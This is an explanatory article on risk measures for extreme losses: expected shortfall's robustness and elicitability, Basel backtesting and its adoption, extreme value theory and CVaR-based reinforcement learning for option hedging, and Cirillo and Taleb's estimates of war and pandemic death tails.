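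Whether a good estimate should ignore an extreme loss depends on where the loss came from. It should ignore a typing error, but if the bank really lost 1,000 in a day, ignoring the loss defeats the purpose of the capital. The definition used by Cont and his co-authors does not distinguish between these cases, because both alter a single observation in 200.

Expected shortfall is stable under a different definition, which also counts how far losses move. Changing one loss in 200 from 10 to 1,000 moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of $990/200 = 4.95$. By the bound behind the robust portfolio ceiling, expected shortfall can then change by at most 40 times that distance, or 198, which is exactly the change observed. This stability is weak because the factor of 40 allows expected shortfall to change much more than the distribution does.

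VaR can be unstable too. If the chance of the insured event in the earlier example rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, the desk's 99% VaR jumps from 0 to 1,000, while its 97.5% expected shortfall rises from 360 to 440. Cont and his co-authors exclude such cases by requiring the quantile to be unique, but a bank whose loss probabilities lie close to the confidence level still faces large swings in VaR. Their result is a good reason to check the data behind an expected shortfall figure carefully, but only a weak reason to use VaR instead, because VaR ignores the size of the losses that bankrupt banks.

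### Can anyone score a forecast of expected shortfall?

A different objection concerns how a supervisor can tell a good forecaster from a bad one. The natural method is to give every forecast a penalty once the outcome is known and see who has the lowest average. This works only if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true value, and only then. A quantity is elicitable if some penalty has this property. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as the penalty. VaR is too, with the penalty $v + (X-v)_+/(1-\alpha)$ for a forecast $v$ and a loss $X$. The expected value of this penalty is the function $g$ from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which is lowest at VaR.

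Gneiting proved in 2011 that expected shortfall is not elicitable. As *What is the best risk measure in practice?* explains, he used the fact that an elicitable quantity must have convex level sets: if two distributions share a value, every mixture of them must share it as well. For example, at the 97.5% level:

- Desk A loses 10 with certainty, so its expected shortfall is 10.
- Desk B loses 20 with probability 1.25% and otherwise nothing. Its expected shortfall is $0.0125 \times 20/0.025$, which is also 10.

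Now a coin toss, which the forecaster does not see, decides which of the two distributions applies. The loss is 20 with probability 0.625%, 10 with probability 50% and otherwise 0, so expected shortfall is

$$\frac{0.00625 \times 20 + 0.01875 \times 10}{0.025} = 12.5.$$

If a penalty rewarded honest forecasts, its expected value would be lowest at a forecast of 10 for desk A and for desk B. The expected penalty under the coin toss is the average of the two desks' expected penalties, so it would also be lowest at 10. The correct forecast is 12.5, so no such penalty can exist.

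Variance fails the same test, yet people have compared forecasts of variance for decades. They manage it by forecasting the mean as well, and expected shortfall has a similar remedy. Desks A and B have the same expected shortfall but different VaRs, 10 and 0. If a forecaster has to report both numbers, the counterexample no longer works. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and expected shortfall are jointly elicitable, and found a whole family of suitable penalties. When expected shortfall is positive, one of them, for forecasts $v$ of VaR and $e$ of expected shortfall, is

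$$\ln e + \frac{1}{e}\left(v + \frac{(X-v)_+}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

Its expected value is $\ln e + g(v)/e$. For any $e$, the minimizing $v$ is VaR, which makes $g(v)$ equal to the true expected shortfall. Setting the derivative $1/e - g(v)/e^2$ to zero then shows that the minimizing $e$ is also the expected shortfall.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, propose comparing two banks' models with a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference between their penalties is too large to be due to chance. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the method can only compare each bank's VaR and expected shortfall forecasts as a pair, so a bank with the better expected shortfall forecast may still lose to a rival because its VaR forecast is worse.

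The method also needs a lot of data. Suppose one model is correct and another gives the right VaR but understates expected shortfall by 20%. With the penalty above and normally distributed losses, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 440 trading days to have an even chance of picking the better model. If losses follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it needs about 4,800 days, or 19 years. Joint elicitability makes a fair comparison possible in principle, but tail losses are still scarce.

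Some authors looked for a risk measure that does not have to be paired with another. Expectiles, which minimise a version of squared error that penalises errors in one direction more heavily, are both elicitable and coherent at suitable levels. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* identifies the risk measure based on them as the only one with both properties, but concludes that expected shortfall and related measures have the most satisfying properties overall.

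Acerbi and Szekely argued in *Backtesting expected shortfall* (2014) that a supervisor may not need to rank forecasters. A backtest usually checks whether one bank's figures are consistent with its own losses, which does not require elicitability. One of their tests adds up the losses on all days when the loss exceeded VaR. If the bank has forecast an expected shortfall of 10 for each of 250 days, the total should be about $250 \times 0.025 \times 10 = 62.5$. To find out how large a total would be suspicious, the tester simulates losses from the bank's own model. For normal losses, the test rejects the model at the 5% level when the total is about 70% higher than expected, or around 106 here.

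*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) offers a method closer to what supervisors already do. Expected shortfall is an average of VaR over all stricter levels, so VaR at a few levels roughly approximates it, and the tester can count how often losses exceed each one. With levels of 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%, for instance, too many losses in the top band would suggest that the model's tail is too thin. But the test shares VaR's main weakness, because the count would be the same however far a loss went beyond the highest level.

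### Backtests that still use VaR

The Committee adopted none of these tests. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* compares each day's result with one-day VaR at 99% and counts the exceptions, or days when the loss was larger. Up to four exceptions in 250 days leave the capital multiplier at 1.5. Five raise it to 1.70, and ten or more raise it to 2.00, at which point the supervisor may also withdraw permission to use the model. Individual trading desks lose permission if they have more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at 97.5%. Both limits are about five times the number a correct model would produce.

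An accurate model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. A model whose reported 99% VaR is really the 97.5% VaR has four or fewer in about a quarter of years. A bank whose losses slightly exceed VaR on three days gets the same multiplier as one that loses 50 times its VaR on each of those days.

Risk.net reported in *In-depth introduction* that some found it odd to keep VaR for backtesting after dropping it for capital. The backtests also use one-day losses and current data, whereas the capital requirement depends on longer horizons and a past year of stress. Supervisors can therefore check whether a bank's model describes ordinary bad days correctly, but no backtest in the rules checks the tail average that sets the capital requirement, and a year of data could do little to check it anyway.

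### Adoption in the EU, the UK and the US

Basel standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The Committee set January 2023 as the effective date, but the large Western markets have been slower to adopt them.

The EU put the framework into its amended capital requirements regulation, and the European Banking Authority set detailed criteria for the price test in its *Final RTS on criteria for assessing risk factor modellability* (2020). In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the date from which the new rules determine capital to 1 January 2027. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed to adopt the Basel expected shortfall model, with banks needing separate permission for each trading desk. In July 2025 it proposed to start the internal-models part on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the package. The US agencies published a proposal based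 on expected shortfall in July 2023 but had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025. On these timetables, banks in the EU, UK and US that use their own models still calculate market-risk capital from VaR and stressed VaR in late 2026.

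## Option hedging with an extrapolated tail

In a year of bank data, about six ten-day periods determine expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. At stricter levels, there may be no observations to average. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, lets analysts use more of the data. They fit a curve to losses that are large but not extreme, then extend it to losses larger than any on record. A rare jump in a share price can cost an option seller far more than an ordinary bad month, and researchers at Concordia University in Montreal have used this method to train programs that hedge options.

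### Excesses over a threshold

Choose a threshold $u$ below VaR and keep only the losses above it. The excess of each one is $Y = X - u$, so with $u = 10$ a loss of 14 has an excess of 4. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from the 1970s, concerns what happens as $u$ rises towards the largest possible loss. Under a condition given below, the distribution of the excesses gets closer and closer to a generalised Pareto distribution:

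$$P(Y \le y) \approx 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the tail index $\xi$ sets how slowly the probability of larger excesses falls. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $1 - e^{-y/\sigma}$, the exponential distribution. If $\xi$ is negative, losses have a maximum. If $\xi$ is positive, the probability falls only as a power of the loss. At $\xi = 0.5$, for example, doubling a very large loss cuts the chance of exceeding it to about a quarter. At $\xi = 1$ or above, the mean and CVaR are both infinite, which may be the case for war deaths.

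The theorem assumes that the distribution of the largest of $n$ independent losses, suitably rescaled, converges as $n$ grows to a limit that is more than a single point. Arsenault, Wang and Chapman (2022), in *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory*, state the theorem with this condition as both necessary and sufficient. They list the normal, exponential, lognormal and Student distributions among the many that satisfy it. The plan that loses either 10,000 or nothing fails the condition, because its excesses over any given threshold between those values are all the same size, and no generalised Pareto distribution puts all its probability on one value.

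Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that a high enough threshold exists for a given accuracy, not that it can be recognised in a sample. Arsenault and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate from fewer than 50 observations, using a risk measure closely related to CVaR. They also apply the approach to overflow volumes from Canadian sewers.

Fitting the curve usually also requires assuming that the losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Financial losses cluster in turbulent periods, so Martins-Filho, Yao and Torero (2016), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, first estimate how the mean and volatility of returns change with market conditions. They then fit the tail to what remains after removing those changes. Their "conditional value-at-risk" is VaR given current conditions. Their theory requires $\xi$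 to be below 1/4 for these adjusted returns, but they acknowledge that many financial series appear to have a tail index of 1/2 or more.

To get CVaR from the fitted curve, write $s = P(X > u)/(1-\alpha)$, the number of times more probable it is to exceed the threshold than to exceed VaR. Setting the fitted probability of a larger loss equal to $1-\alpha$ gives

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(s^\xi - 1\right).$$

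The excesses over any higher threshold $v$ also follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same $\xi$ and a scale of $\sigma + \xi(v-u)$. Their mean is that scale divided by $1-\xi$. Taking $v$ to be VaR and adding the mean excess to it gives the formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^\xi - 1}{\xi}\right).$$

At $\xi = 0$ this becomes $u + \sigma(1 + \ln s)$. The formula requires $\xi < 1$ and a threshold no higher than VaR.

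### An estimate from 2,000 losses

Suppose an analyst has 2,000 losses and wants CVaR at $\alpha = 0.998$. The empirical estimate is the mean of the four worst. The analyst instead sets the threshold at the 90% quantile, which is 10, and fits a scale of 5 to the 200 excesses. Exceeding the threshold is $0.1/0.002 = 50$ times as probable as exceeding VaR, so $s = 50$. The answer then depends on the tail index:

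| $\xi$ | VaR at 0.998 | CVaR at 0.998 | CVaR at 0.9998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 53 | 93 |
| 0.4 | 57 | 97 | 248 |
| 0.6 | 89 | 220 | 869 |

As $\xi$ increases from 0.2 to 0.6, CVaR rises about fourfold at $\alpha = 0.998$ and about ninefold at $\alpha = 0.9998$, so the tail index matters more when the analyst extrapolates further.

Two hundred excesses do not determine the tail index $\xi$ very well. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the large-sample variance of its maximum-likelihood estimate as $(1+\xi)^2/k$, where $k$ is the number of excesses. For an estimate of 0.4, the standard error is $1.4/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.1, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Errors in the scale partly offset errors in the tail index, because samples with a higher estimate of the tail index usually have a lower estimate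 of the scale. Allowing for this narrows the range of CVaR from 53–220 to about 60–190.

A CVaR ceiling of 100 would be very hard to enforce with such an estimate. The losses satisfy it at $\xi = 0.40$ but not at $\xi = 0.41$. Estimating $\xi$ to within 0.02 would take about 19,000 excesses, or 190,000 losses.

Fitting the tail is still better than averaging four losses, provided that the excesses follow the fitted family. In this example, the large-sample formula in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) gives the fitted CVaR a standard error of about 29 when $\xi = 0.4$. The mean of the four worst losses has a standard error of about 49, and would need nearly three times as much data to match the fit's precision. Fitting helps more when tails are heavier, since the variance of the empirical estimate is infinite at $\xi = 0.5$ and above.

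### Choosing the threshold

The threshold was given in the example, but in practice the analyst has to choose it. If it is too low, the excesses include ordinary losses that follow a different pattern from the tail, which biases the estimate. If it is too high, few excesses remain and the variance is large. Raising the threshold in the example from 10 to 20 would leave about 46 excesses if $\xi = 0.4$, and the 95% interval for $\xi$ would run from about 0 to 0.8.

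Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods for choosing how many losses to keep. They reject keeping a fixed percentage, because the estimates converge on the truth only if the percentage shrinks as the sample grows. They also suggest keeping at least about 20 excesses, however small the sample.

The fitted tail index can converge very slowly to its limit. For normally distributed losses the limit is 0, but Belzile and Davison point out that the fitted value is negative at any practical threshold. An analyst who extrapolates far enough with a negative index will reach a maximum loss, although normally distributed losses have no maximum.

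A good fit to the excesses doesn't guarantee a good extrapolation either. In the example with $\xi = 0.4$, half of the 200 excesses are below 4, so they come from losses between 10 and 14. The CVaR estimate concerns losses above 57, but the fit depends mostly on much smaller ones.

Belzile and Davison compared the methods on summer rainfall in Padova between 1878 and 2016. One version of a Bayesian check suggested that every threshold was unsuitable, while another suggested that the lowest would do. More reassuringly, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rainfall expected once in 100 years barely changed with the threshold, even though the estimated tail index varied considerably. But the record spans 139 years, so this estimate required little extrapolation. Agreement between thresholds would be less reassuring for an event expected once in 10,000 years.

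An analyst can choose a threshold for a single rainfall record by inspecting plots, but a program that learns by trial and error has to choose a new one every time its losses change, which may happen hundreds of times. The Concordia researchers therefore use an automated method that Bader, Yan and Zhang presented in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) and used to map extreme rainfall at hundreds of sites in the western United States.

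The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution above each of a series of thresholds, from low to high, and tests each fit. In the Concordia version this is an Anderson–Darling test, which compares the observed excesses with the fitted distribution and gives extra weight to the tails. A small p-value means a poor fit. A rule called ForwardStop then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(1-p_i) \le \gamma,$$

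where $\gamma$ is a chosen significance level such as 0.1, rejects the first $k$ thresholds, and normally selects the next one. For p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.60, the running averages are 0.001, 0.011, 0.024, 0.146 and 0.300. The first three are below 0.1, so the rule selects the fourth threshold. Averaging in this way takes account of the fact that the tests come in order, which Bader and his co-authors say earlier attempts had failed to do.

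However, a threshold can pass the test only because there are too few excesses to reveal a poor fit, and this becomes more likely as the threshold rises. The test also cannot check the fit in the part of the tail where no losses have been observed.

### Correcting the bias

Troop and colleagues tried to make a low threshold safer by estimating the bias and subtracting it. They attribute the bias to the difference between the true tail and the fitted family at any finite threshold, and to errors in the estimates of $\xi$ and $\sigma$, which come from excesses that only approximately follow that family. Both biases depend on how quickly the true tail approaches its limiting form as the threshold rises, so the method must also estimate that rate.

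They tested the correction at $\alpha = 0.998$ on simulated losses from 15 heavy-tailed distributions, drawing 1,000 samples of up to 50,000 losses from each. The corrected estimate had the lowest root-mean-square error in every case except a few with only 5,000 losses. On some distributions, the plain average of the worst losses was less biased than either fitted estimate, but it varied so much between samples that its overall error was usually larger. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, used the uncorrected estimate to choose repeatedly between options with unknown losses. In that setting, the estimate improved on averaging for only some distributions.

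The correction works less well when the tail approaches its limit slowly, which is when it is most needed. For one such distribution, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true CVaR only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 losses. Belzile and Davison are sceptical of the whole approach because the functions describing the speed of convergence are so hard to estimate that it seems impossible to use them in data analysis. Troop and colleagues' simulations suggest that this is too pessimistic for some common distributions. But an analyst with real data doesn't know which distribution they have, so cannot tell whether their interval is reliable.

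### Training a hedge on the fitted tail

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, used the fitted tail to train a policy, the rule by which a learning agent chooses its actions. Their objective is to minimise CVaR directly, without a ceiling. (Agents that maximise something else under a CVaR ceiling raise further problems.)

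The training method is a form of policy gradient. The program simulates a batch of episodes under the current policy and estimates CVaR from their losses. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, simulates the episodes again with the same random numbers, and measures how much the estimate changes. Finally, it moves the parameters in the direction that lowers CVaR and repeats the process. A noisy estimate can move the parameters in the wrong direction, so Davar and colleagues replace the empirical CVaR with the CVaR computed from the fitted tail. They choose a threshold for the current policy and keep it fixed while they test the small changes.

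Their first experiment used 2,000 episodes per step at $\alpha = 0.998$, so only four losses entered each empirical estimate. The policy had one parameter, $\theta$, and the losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution with scale $(\theta - 0.4)^2 + 2$ and a tail index of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The fitted family was therefore exactly right at every threshold. Over 50 runs, training with the fitted tail approached the best policy, $\theta = 0.4$, faster than training with the empirical estimate, and the advantage grew with the tail index.

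This experiment was very favourable to the method. The policy with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest mean loss, because both are proportional to the scale. An agent that ignored the tail and minimised the average of all 2,000 losses would have aimed for the same $\theta$. The result shows that the fitted estimate is less noisy than the empirical one, but not that extrapolation can find a safer policy than methods that ignore the tail.

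The hedging experiment is harder. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, so the seller loses money if the share price rises far above the strike. The seller can hold shares to offset small price movements, but the number needed changes with the share price, at a rate called gamma. The seller can reduce gamma by buying other options. In the simulated market those options are expensive, with prices that imply four times the actual variance of returns. The policy is a single number, the fraction of gamma to offset.

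Davar and colleagues first found the best fraction by simulating a million price paths for each of several values and averaging the worst 1,000 losses. At $\alpha = 0.999$ the best fraction was about 0.60, with a CVaR of about 40 for a share that started at 1,000. They then trained policies with either 1,000 or 10,000 paths per step, so the empirical estimate used only one or ten losses. Over 100 runs, the fitted tail gave much smaller errors in both the chosen fraction and the estimated CVaR, especially with 1,000 paths. Neither method settled on the true optimum, which they attribute to bias in both estimates at these sample sizes.

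### The neural-network version

Changing one parameter at a time is practical for a policy with one parameter, but the policy in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) is a neural network with nearly 10,000. Its inputs are the share price, the time left and the current holding, and its output is the number of shares to hold next. Changing its parameters one at a time would require nearly 10,000 extra estimates of CVaR for every update. The paper replaces this method with automatic differentiation, which calculates the effect of every parameter in a single pass through the computation.

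To make the estimate easy to differentiate, they fit the tail from the mean $\bar{Y}$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{Y}^2}{S^2}\right), \qquad \hat\sigma = \bar{Y}(1-\hat\xi).$$

If the program finds no acceptable threshold, it falls back on empirical CVaR.

The simulated seller has sold an option with a strike of 140 on a share that costs 100, and adjusts its shareholding every day for 63 trading days. The share price usually moves gradually, but about once in ten years it jumps, typically by around 50%. Daily adjustments come too late for a jump, so only shares bought beforehand protect the seller.

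Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one set of policies on empirical CVaR and another on the fitted tail, both at $\alpha = 0.999$ and with everything else the same. In four training runs with each method, the fitted tail lowered CVaR on validation paths faster at first and with less variation between runs. After about 20 of the 50 passes through the data, the two methods performed equally well.

They then compared the trained policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and 3,000 extreme ones. A path counted as extreme if the option's final payoff was in the highest 0.1%, which in this market meant the share price more than doubled. The hedging error is the seller's final loss, so a negative error is a gain.

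| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, empirical CVaR | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, empirical CVaR | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail reduces the mean error by 43% and the 95th percentile by 28% on extreme paths, while the two policies barely differ on ordinary paths.

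### Did extrapolation cause the improvement?

Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against treating the improvement in the extreme test as an equal reduction in overall risk, because the test includes only paths with extreme payoffs. CVaR at 0.999 is the largest mean loss over any set of outcomes with a total probability of 0.1%. The means of 17.49 and 10.03 come from one such set, which the researchers chose by the size of the payoff, so they are lower bounds on each policy's CVaR. The policy trained on the fitted tail could have its worst losses on other paths, for instance if it buys many shares and their price then falls. The two policies' similar CVaRs at the end of training are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

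The results of the two tests also seem inconsistent. Among 100,000 ordinary paths, about 100 should have payoffs in the top 0.1%. For the policy trained on empirical CVaR, about five of those should produce errors above 49.22, the 95th percentile in the extreme test. Yet the largest error on any ordinary path was 50.09. If both tests used the same policy, the chance of seeing no error above 50.09 is only about 1%. This may be luck, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment.

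If the fitted tail helps because extreme losses are scarce, its advantage should shrink as the number of training paths grows. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths, which leaves between 50 and 400 losses in the worst 0.1%, compared with one or ten in the earlier hedging test. The fitted tail did better on extreme paths at all four sizes, but neither method improved steadily with more paths. This persistent advantage suggests that the method is reliable, but it weakens the usual explanation that the method helps because extreme losses are scarce.

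Another explanation is that the two objectives reward different behaviour however much data there is. Substituting the formulas for $\hat\xi$ and $\hat\sigma$ into the CVaR formula gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = u + \bar{Y}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\hat\xi}-1}{\hat\xi}\right).$$

The program therefore minimises a combination of the threshold and the mean and variance of all losses above it. Because variance depends on squared losses, this objective may push the policy to guard against the largest losses more than true CVaR would. That could be useful, but a penalty on the variance of large losses might then work just as well without extreme value theory.

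The estimate also limits how heavy the fitted tail can be. $\hat\xi$ is always below 1/2, whatever the data, and the program raises any negative value to zero. In the example with 2,000 losses, if $\xi$ is really 0.6 and the sample mean of the excesses is exactly right, the estimate of CVaR is at most 174, while the true value is 220. Davar and colleagues found the greatest benefit from the fitted tail when $\xi$ was 0.8, a value that this version cannot represent.

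Some limit on the tail index makes practical sense, because with the same threshold and scale, an estimate of 0.95 would put CVaR at about 4,300, and one such batch could derail the training run. Davar and colleagues also rejected any threshold that gave a tail index above 0.9, and in their hedging test they estimated $\xi$ by the same moment method for stability. But limiting the tail index is also an assumption about catastrophes, and it makes them look milder. The fallback on empirical CVaR also complicates the comparison, because the more often the program uses it, the less the results can show about extrapolation.

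All the losses in these experiments come from simulators. In the neural-network test, about 2.5% of paths contain a jump, so even the smallest training set has more than 1,000 such paths. The method has to extrapolate from moderate jumps to large ones that follow the same formula, which is where it should work best. With a simulator, one can also generate more paths, as Davar and colleagues did to find the best hedge. The fitted tail then saves computing time, which can be valuable when training takes hundreds of updates, but it doesn't provide information that more simulation couldn't.

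### Catastrophes with a different cause

A seller who learns from real prices may have no jumps to extrapolate from. If jumps happen once in ten years on average, a ten-year record has a 37% chance of containing none. The chance that the share rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days is about 0.03% without jumps and about 1.5% with them. Hedging errors from ordinary price movements can help the seller learn about larger ordinary movements, but not about how often a takeover bid or a scientific discovery will raise the price by half overnight.

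The example with 2,000 losses shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the ordinary losses have a tail index of 0.2, so their CVaR at $\alpha = 0.998$ is 53. A separate cause, such as a fire or a fraud, produces a loss of 10,000 with probability one in 10,000. The sample has an 82% chance of containing no such loss. If it contains none, the 200 excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution perfectly, every threshold passes the test, and the estimate is about 53, while the true CVaR is about 550.

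More data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer, because the confidence interval for $\xi$ would shrink as ordinary losses accumulated. Bias correction would not help either, since it compares moderate losses with somewhat larger ones from the same record. Allowing for uncertainty in $\xi$ also helps little. With 200 excesses and an estimate of 0.2, the upper end of the 95% interval is only about 0.37, and CVaR at that value would be just under 90, less than a sixth of the true figure.

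All of this is consistent with the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which concerns the limit as the threshold keeps rising. Here the fitted curve describes the tail correctly only above 10,000, where only the ordinary cause is left. That cause produces a loss above 10,000 about once in 100 trillion trials, so nobody will ever observe one. At any threshold the analyst would use, the excesses include no losses from the second cause.

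Extrapolation is more reasonable when the same mechanism produces both moderate and extreme losses. Heavy and very heavy rain may come from storms that differ mainly in intensity, so a long record of heavy rain provides evidence about very heavy rain. Even then, a dam that holds back every moderate flood but fails in a larger one causes a new kind of loss. A goodness-of-fit test on losses below such a threshold cannot detect it, so the analyst has to decide from knowledge of the mechanism whether one exists.

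If there is a second cause, its contribution needs a separate estimate, much as banks need a stress scenario for a risk factor with too few prices. In the example, the fitted tail can be used to estimate the ordinary losses' contribution to CVaR, which is about 50. The other 500 is $pM/(1-\alpha)$, and both $p$ and $M$ have to be estimated from sources other than the 2,000 losses.

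## War deaths and tails whose mean may be infinite

When the tail index $\xi$ is 1 or above, CVaR is infinite at every confidence level, so it exceeds any finite ceiling. Halving the exposure still leaves CVaR infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review of such distributions, warns that expected shortfall is then hard to interpret as a capital reserve.

An analyst might not notice that a tail's mean is infinite, because the empirical CVaR of any sample is finite, though it keeps growing as data accumulate. At $\xi = 1.5$, the typical sample mean doubles each time the sample size quadruples, so a plan could meet a CVaR ceiling on a short record and exceed it on a longer one. The record of war deaths appears to have a tail like this.

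### Two thousand years of conflicts

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Most are wars between or within states, but the list also includes mass killings by the regimes of Stalin and Mao.

To compare wars from different centuries, they multiplied each death toll by the ratio of world population in 2015 to world population at the time. This greatly increases the tolls of early wars. The Second World War goes from 73 million deaths to about 230 million, while the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China goes from 13 million to about 390 million. The largest conflict after rescaling is China's Three Kingdoms war in the third century, which may have killed 19% of humanity, equivalent to 1.35 billion people in 2015.

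Many of these death tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb say that even 13 million could be ten times too high. They therefore drew each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates and refitted the tail, which hardly changed the tail index. They also removed up to 10% of the larger conflicts at random, 100,000 times. The index stayed above 1 in more than 99% of these samples.

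They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, as in the hedging experiments. For the original tolls, the threshold was 25,000 deaths, which 331 conflicts exceeded, and $\xi$ was 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. For the rescaled tolls, the threshold was 145,000 and $\xi$ was 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13. Both estimates are at least four standard errors above 1. They also checked the share of all deaths that came from the largest conflict. If the mean is finite, this share shrinks towards zero as conflicts accumulate, but it did not do so here, most clearly in the rescaled data.

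### The shadow mean

The expected death toll of a large war must be finite, since no war can kill more people than there are, but a tail index of 1.59, taken literally, means that it is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the fitted curve describes the wars on record well but must fail at some death toll below the world population, too far out for the data to show. They deal with this in three steps.

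**Stretch the scale.** Let $L$ be the threshold of 145,000 and $H$ the world population in 2015, 7.2 billion. Replace each rescaled toll $y$ by

$$z = L + H\ln\frac{H-L}{H-y}.$$

This barely changes most tolls. A toll of 10 million becomes 10.007 million, and that of the Three Kingdoms war rises from 1.35 to 1.50 billion. But the toll of a war that killed 90% of humanity would rise from 6.5 to 16.6 billion, and that of a war that killed everyone would become infinite, so the stretched losses have no upper limit.

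A generalised Pareto distribution with an infinite mean is no longer absurd on the stretched scale. Fitting one to the tail gives $\xi = 1.59$ and a scale $\sigma$ of about 497,000, almost the same as before stretching.

**Return to deaths.** Undo the stretching with $y = H - (H-L)e^{-(z-L)/H}$, which can never exceed $H$, and take the mean under the fitted distribution. With $x = \sigma/(\xi H)$, the result is

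$$L + (H-L)\,e^{x}x^{1/\xi}\,\Gamma\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{\xi},\,x\right), \qquad \Gamma(a,x) = \int_x^\infty t^{a-1}e^{-t}\,dt.$$

They call this the "shadow mean" because it is not visible in the data. It is the mean toll of conflicts above the threshold, so it is a CVaR with a VaR of 145,000 deaths. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) extends the method to higher thresholds and suggests using it for other losses with a very high upper limit, such as a bank's operational losses.

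For wars above the threshold, the sample mean is 17.7 million deaths and the reported shadow mean is 36.9 million, or 2.1 times as many. At other thresholds between 50,000 and a million, the ratio ranges from 1.9 to 2.9. However, putting the published $\xi$ and $\sigma$ into the published formula gives a shadow mean of only 30.5 million, which lowers the ratio to 1.7.

About 63% of that 30.5 million comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share of humanity than the Three Kingdoms war did. No war has been that deadly, but under the fitted tail, each conflict above the threshold has about a one-in-200 chance of being so.

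### Why the sample mean is usually too low

We should expect a gap in this direction from heavy tails, even when the true mean is finite. For example, a Pareto distribution with $P(X > x) = x^{-1/\xi}$ for $x \ge 1$ has mean $1/(1-\xi)$, which is 10 when $\xi = 0.9$. Losses above the level exceeded on average once in $n$ draws contribute a share $n^{-(1-\xi)}$ of this mean, here $n^{-0.1}$, and a sample of $n$ losses will often contain none of them.

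| Sample size $n$ | Share of the mean from losses rarer than 1 in $n$ | Median sample mean (true mean 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 7.9 |

The sample mean is still correct on average, because an occasional sample contains an enormous loss and far overshoots the true mean. In large samples, the chance that the sample mean falls below the true mean is close to the tail index $\xi$ whenever $\xi$ is between 1/2 and 1, so here it is about 90%. The median error shrinks as $n^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with four times for losses with finite variance. The median sample mean would reach 9 only with more than a billion observations.

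Fitting the tail avoids this bias, but the estimated mean is sensitive to $\xi$. It would be 6.7 if $\xi$ were estimated at 0.85 and 20 if $\xi$ were estimated at 0.95.

### Pandemics and a rival curve

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. For the 25 that killed more than about 200,000, the estimated tail index was 1.62, close to the figure for wars. The standard error was 0.52, which gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.6, so these data alone do not rule out a finite mean. The paper gives a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for these 25 epidemics, against a sample mean of 13.9 million. That shadow mean uses a scale adjusted to cover all 72 epidemics; with the scale fitted to the 25, the same formula gives about 57 million.

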